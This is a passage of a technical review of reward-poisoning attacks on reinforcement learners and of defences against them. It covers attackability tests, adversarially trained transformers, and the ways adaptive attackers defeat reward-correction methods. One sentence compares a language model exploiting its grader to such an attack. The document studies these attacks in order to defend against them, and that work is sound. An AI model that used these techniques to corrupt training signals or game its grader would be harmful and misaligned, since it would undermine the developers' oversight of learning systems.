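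The comparison between polynomial and exponential time is inexact on both sides. In the chain, the attacker has a preferred action in every state, so the bound for the adaptive attack is also exponential, but the measured time grew only in proportion to the chain's length. The exponential bound for fixed attacks is an upper limit for one particular attack, so a better fixed attack could still be fast. However, the time taken by the best fixed attack the researchers found also grew roughly exponentially as the chain went from 3 to 12 states.

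An adaptive attacker can be trained with reinforcement learning. Without the hand-built attack as a starting point, the trained attacker never got the learner to take every target action in any of four tests. It did better when it started from that attack, and in one 10-by-10 grid task it imposed the target policy in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-built attack alone. A trained attacker also ruined a deep Q-network's performance on CartPole much faster than an attacker that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

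### When the task resists a cheap attack

The 2020 paper counts the steps before the agent obeys but ignores how much the attacker changes rewards afterwards. In the robot attack with changes of 0.4, the attacker has to add 0.4 to the hall's reward at every step indefinitely. To stop changing rewards once the robot obeys, the attacker must leave that reward at 1 and lower the rewards for leaving the hall and sweeping the kitchen by more than 0.8 each.

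Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when an attack can succeed with such small changes to the rewards. They study no-regret learners, whose average loss per episode compared with the best policy tends to zero. A task is attackable if an attacker can make any such learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change in rewards, averaged over all episodes, also tends to zero.

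They study linear Markov decision processes, where a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and the probabilities of the next state are linear in the features too. The test looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead $m$:

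$$\max_{m,\,\theta^\dagger}\; m \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + m \\[2pt] \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h \\[2pt] \|\theta^\dagger_h\| \le \sqrt{d} \end{cases}$$

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ can reach, and the first covers every action $a$ that the policy doesn't take. The first condition makes the target action look better than every other action by at least $m$. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker corrupts nothing when the learner takes that action. The third keeps the false rewards within the model's normal range. With a finite number of states and actions, standard software can solve the problem efficiently.

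They proved that the task is attackable exactly when the largest $m$ is positive. The attacker then reports true rewards when the learner does what the attacker wants and false ones otherwise, so that every deviation appears to lower the learner's return by at least $m$. A no-regret learner deviates less and less often, so the attacker needs to falsify rewards less and less often too. If the largest $m$ is zero or negative, at least one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, withstands every attack that alters rewards only slightly in total.

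An invented example shows how a task can resist an attack. A dial has three evenly spaced settings with true rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner assumes that the reward changes in a straight line across them. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the lowest setting can report rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which lie on a line and give that setting a lead of 0.1. An attacker who wants the middle setting can't succeed with little corruption. Any line that passes through 0.4 at the middle setting and falls on one side must rise on the other, so the middle setting can at best tie with the others.

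The learner's assumption provides this protection. If an attacker reported rewards of 0 at both ends, a learner that kept a separate average for each setting would settle on the middle. So resistance depends on the features as well as the task, and the theorem guarantees only that some standard learner will resist. The linear learner in effect recovers rewards, since it replaces individual rewards with a model's predictions. Its model is too rigid to fit the false rewards, whereas a flexible network like the one in the distributional reward critic could fit them exactly.

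The paper links its test to the 2020 thresholds. For a finite table of states, with a cap of $\Delta$ on each change instead of the limit on the weights, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the largest lead as

$$m = \frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(\Delta - \Delta_3)$$

where $\Delta_3 = (1+\gamma)g/2$ is the threshold above which the 2020 paper guarantees success. This is the lead that the fixed attack from 2020 achieves, but it is not an exact boundary for every attack. For the robot, the formula puts the boundary at 0.76. The attacker actually needs changes of more than 0.4 if it is willing to pay for ever and more than 0.8 if it isn't.

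The test also covers the two-step task from Rangi and colleagues, where limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 ruled out an attack. The largest possible lead in that task is −0.1.

#### Predictions and results

To apply the test to simulated control tasks, the researchers used the CTRL method to learn features that make each task approximately linear. Training is partly random, so the same task can produce different sets of features, some attackable and some robust according to the test. They collected 100 sets of each kind for each task and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid, it wanted the agent to miss the goal.

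The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction, in per cent. An attack counted as low-cost if its total cost later fell below a straight line fitted to its total cost early in training.

| Task | Attackable: attack was cheap | Attackable: agent learned the target behaviour | Robust: attack was not cheap | Robust: agent did not learn the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
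| HalfCheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The predictions were good, but the agent still learned the target behaviour in 7 to 12 per cent of the cases classed as robust. The results also can't show whether HalfCheetah itself is safe, since it appears in both groups. The researchers stopped feature learning early to get enough examples of each kind, so some of the features may describe the task poorly. They acknowledge that a result for the learned linear model may not hold for the original task.

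In a separate test with artificial linear tasks, they added errors to the inputs of the optimisation problem. When the lead was clearly positive or negative, moderate errors in the reward weights rarely changed the verdict. When the lead was within 0.1 of zero, the largest errors reduced agreement with the original verdict to 60 per cent. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even small errors in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature errors is the most serious limit in practice, because a defender usually has to learn the features.

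The paper also gives an attack for when the attacker doesn't know the task in advance. The attacker estimates what they need while the agent trains, and the total attack cost is of order $T^{3/4}$ under several extra assumptions. If this attack can't find a suitable plan, the task may still be unsafe, because a different attack might work.

### Training a learner against its attacker

A designer can also expose the learner to attacks in advance. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* does this with a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network that predicts the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. Designers first train the DPT on many tasks. On a new task, its parameters stay fixed but it still learns from the growing record, so false rewards can mislead it after training.

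In the main experiment, each task has five actions whose average true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. The learner gets 500 steps, over which choosing at random would earn about 167 less than always taking the best action. The attacker can alter each reward with probability 0.4. It learns five amounts, one to add to each action's rewards, and a penalty discourages it from letting their Euclidean norm exceed 3. Subtracting 3 from the best action's rewards 40 per cent of the time lowers their average by 1.2, which is enough to make that action look worse than any other.

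The learner trained on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. In each round, every attacker adjusted its changes to reduce the learner's true reward, without steering it toward a target policy, and the learner practised predicting the truly best action from the corrupted record.

The study calls these attackers non-adaptive because they ignore what the learner has done so far in the current task. They do adapt to the defence, since each one trains against a particular learner. These are the average regrets after 20 rounds of training, where the random attack adds amounts that nobody has optimised:

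| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this learner | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with robust training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Ordinary DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms. The version of UCB with trimmed averages, a form of reward filtering, discards the highest and lowest 40 per cent of each action's rewards. It hardly helped against an attacker trained to beat it. If the attacker greatly lowers every reward it corrupts, trimming removes the false rewards but also the highest 40 per cent, which are all genuine. This leaves the lowest third of the genuine rewards, whose average is about 0.33 too low. The best two of five actions differ by only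 about 0.17 on average, so this error can easily change which one looks best.

Robust training worked well against trained attackers but gave the highest regret of the six under the random attack. One possible reason is that a trained attacker mostly needs to make the best action look bad, so the learner may be able to identify that action from a run of implausibly low rewards. Random changes give no such clue. In a related experiment, where the actions shared features, the robust learner's regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without one. This fits the explanation, although the margins of error overlap.

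The adaptive attacker is a second transformer that sees the learner's actions and the true rewards so far, and chooses each false reward accordingly. It adapts both to the defence and to the learner's progress. The next table gives regrets after 400 rounds of training, with both attackers trained against the robust learner:

| Learner | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
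| Trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary DPT | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Practice against non-adaptive attackers gave the learner almost no protection against the adaptive one. Its regret was 88.1, about the same as that of trimmed averages, which had no training. Practice against adaptive attackers cut the regret to 37.1, but the learner then did worse when nobody attacked. Regrets under adaptive attack varied a lot between runs, but the drop from 88.1 to 37.1 is much larger than the margins of error, which were about 20 for most learners.

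The advantage was smaller in tasks with several states. In one test, each learner faced an attacker adapted to it on a small grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2. The robust DPT earned 242 per episode, compared with 144 for the ordinary DPT. Natural policy gradient earned 229, but it first needed 100 practice episodes in each new grid. With no attack, the ordinary DPT earned 307 and the robust DPT earned 267.

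Robust training needs the correct action for each training task, which a defender against reward corruption often lacks. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the correct actions with the second-best action, the regret against a trained attacker rose from 24.2 to 41.2. Attackers stronger than those in training did less harm than these replacements. A learner trained with an attack budget of 1 had a regret of 29 when the budget was 3 and 35 when it was 5.

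The paper argues that an ideally trained learner infers which tasks could have produced the record, allowing for the attacker's changes. This is close to reward recovery, although the learner never outputs an estimate of the true reward. This approach depends on being able to identify the true averages from the corrupted rewards, and on new tasks resembling those in training.

### How a changing error rate defeats a correction

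The experiments that introduced surrogate rewards, the distributional reward critic and ADG did not include an attacker who tracked the agent's learning or tailored the corruption to the correction method. The closest measurement here is the test of trimmed averages, but it concerns a filter rather than reward recovery. The effects of adaptive attacks on reward recovery described below are therefore deductions from how the methods work.

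Surrogate rewards rely on every true reward of the same value having the same chance of error. Suppose action A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and action B 60 per cent, and the agent tries them equally often. The attacker hides 40 per cent of A's successes and none of B's, so A appears to succeed 48 per cent of the time. Across both actions, the attacker has hidden about 23 per cent of successes. A defender who knows this figure divides both rates by 0.77 and gets 62 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B, so B still looks better. With two reward values, a single correction applies the same increasing linear function to every action's average reward, so it can't change which of two averages is higher.

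The overall error rate also changes as the attack succeeds. Once the agent prefers B and tries A on only 5 per cent of steps, the attacker is hiding less than 3 per cent of all successes, although it treats A as before. A defender who monitors the overall rate would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared. Attackers can also make the rate depend more directly on the agent's progress, as in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, where the attacker alters rewards only when the agent's recent average is above a threshold. A language model that learns to exploit its grader changes the error rate in a similar way without an attacker.

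Majority voting and the reward critic can use a different correction for each action, so the attacker must corrupt more rewards. Suppose action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0.7. To make A look worse than B, the attacker must replace just over 30 per cent of A's rewards with 0 if the agent averages its rewards, and just over half if it uses the critic. But if the agent tries A on only 5 per cent of steps, half of A's rewards are just 2.5 per cent of the total. The attacker can therefore outnumber the clean rewards with the fewest corruptions for actions that the agent already rarely tries.

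Wang and colleagues suggest discarding old observations so that the estimated error rates can follow changes in the noise. This helps when a sensor's faults drift, but it also helps an attacker who starts late. If the agent has already seen 1,000 honest rewards for A, the attacker needs more than 1,000 false ones to win a vote over the whole history, but only 51 if the defender keeps just the latest 100 rewards for A.

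When an agent learns from a stored dataset, the attacker can't adapt to its progress, because training starts only after the attack is over. The attacker can still plan for the repair method. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacking stored data is easier in one respect, because the attacker can see all the data before changing any of it.

The lower threshold from the 2020 paper suggests how accurate a correction needs to be. If the error left in every corrected reward is smaller than $(1-\gamma)g/2$, which is 0.04 for the robot, the attacker can't impose the target policy, however closely it watches the agent. The reward critic can't detect a change that stays within one of its intervals, so even if it always picks the right interval, its intervals must be no wider than 0.04 to give this guarantee. Covering the robot's rewards from 0 to 2 would take at least 50 intervals, and each would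 need enough honest data to remain the most common interval where it is correct.
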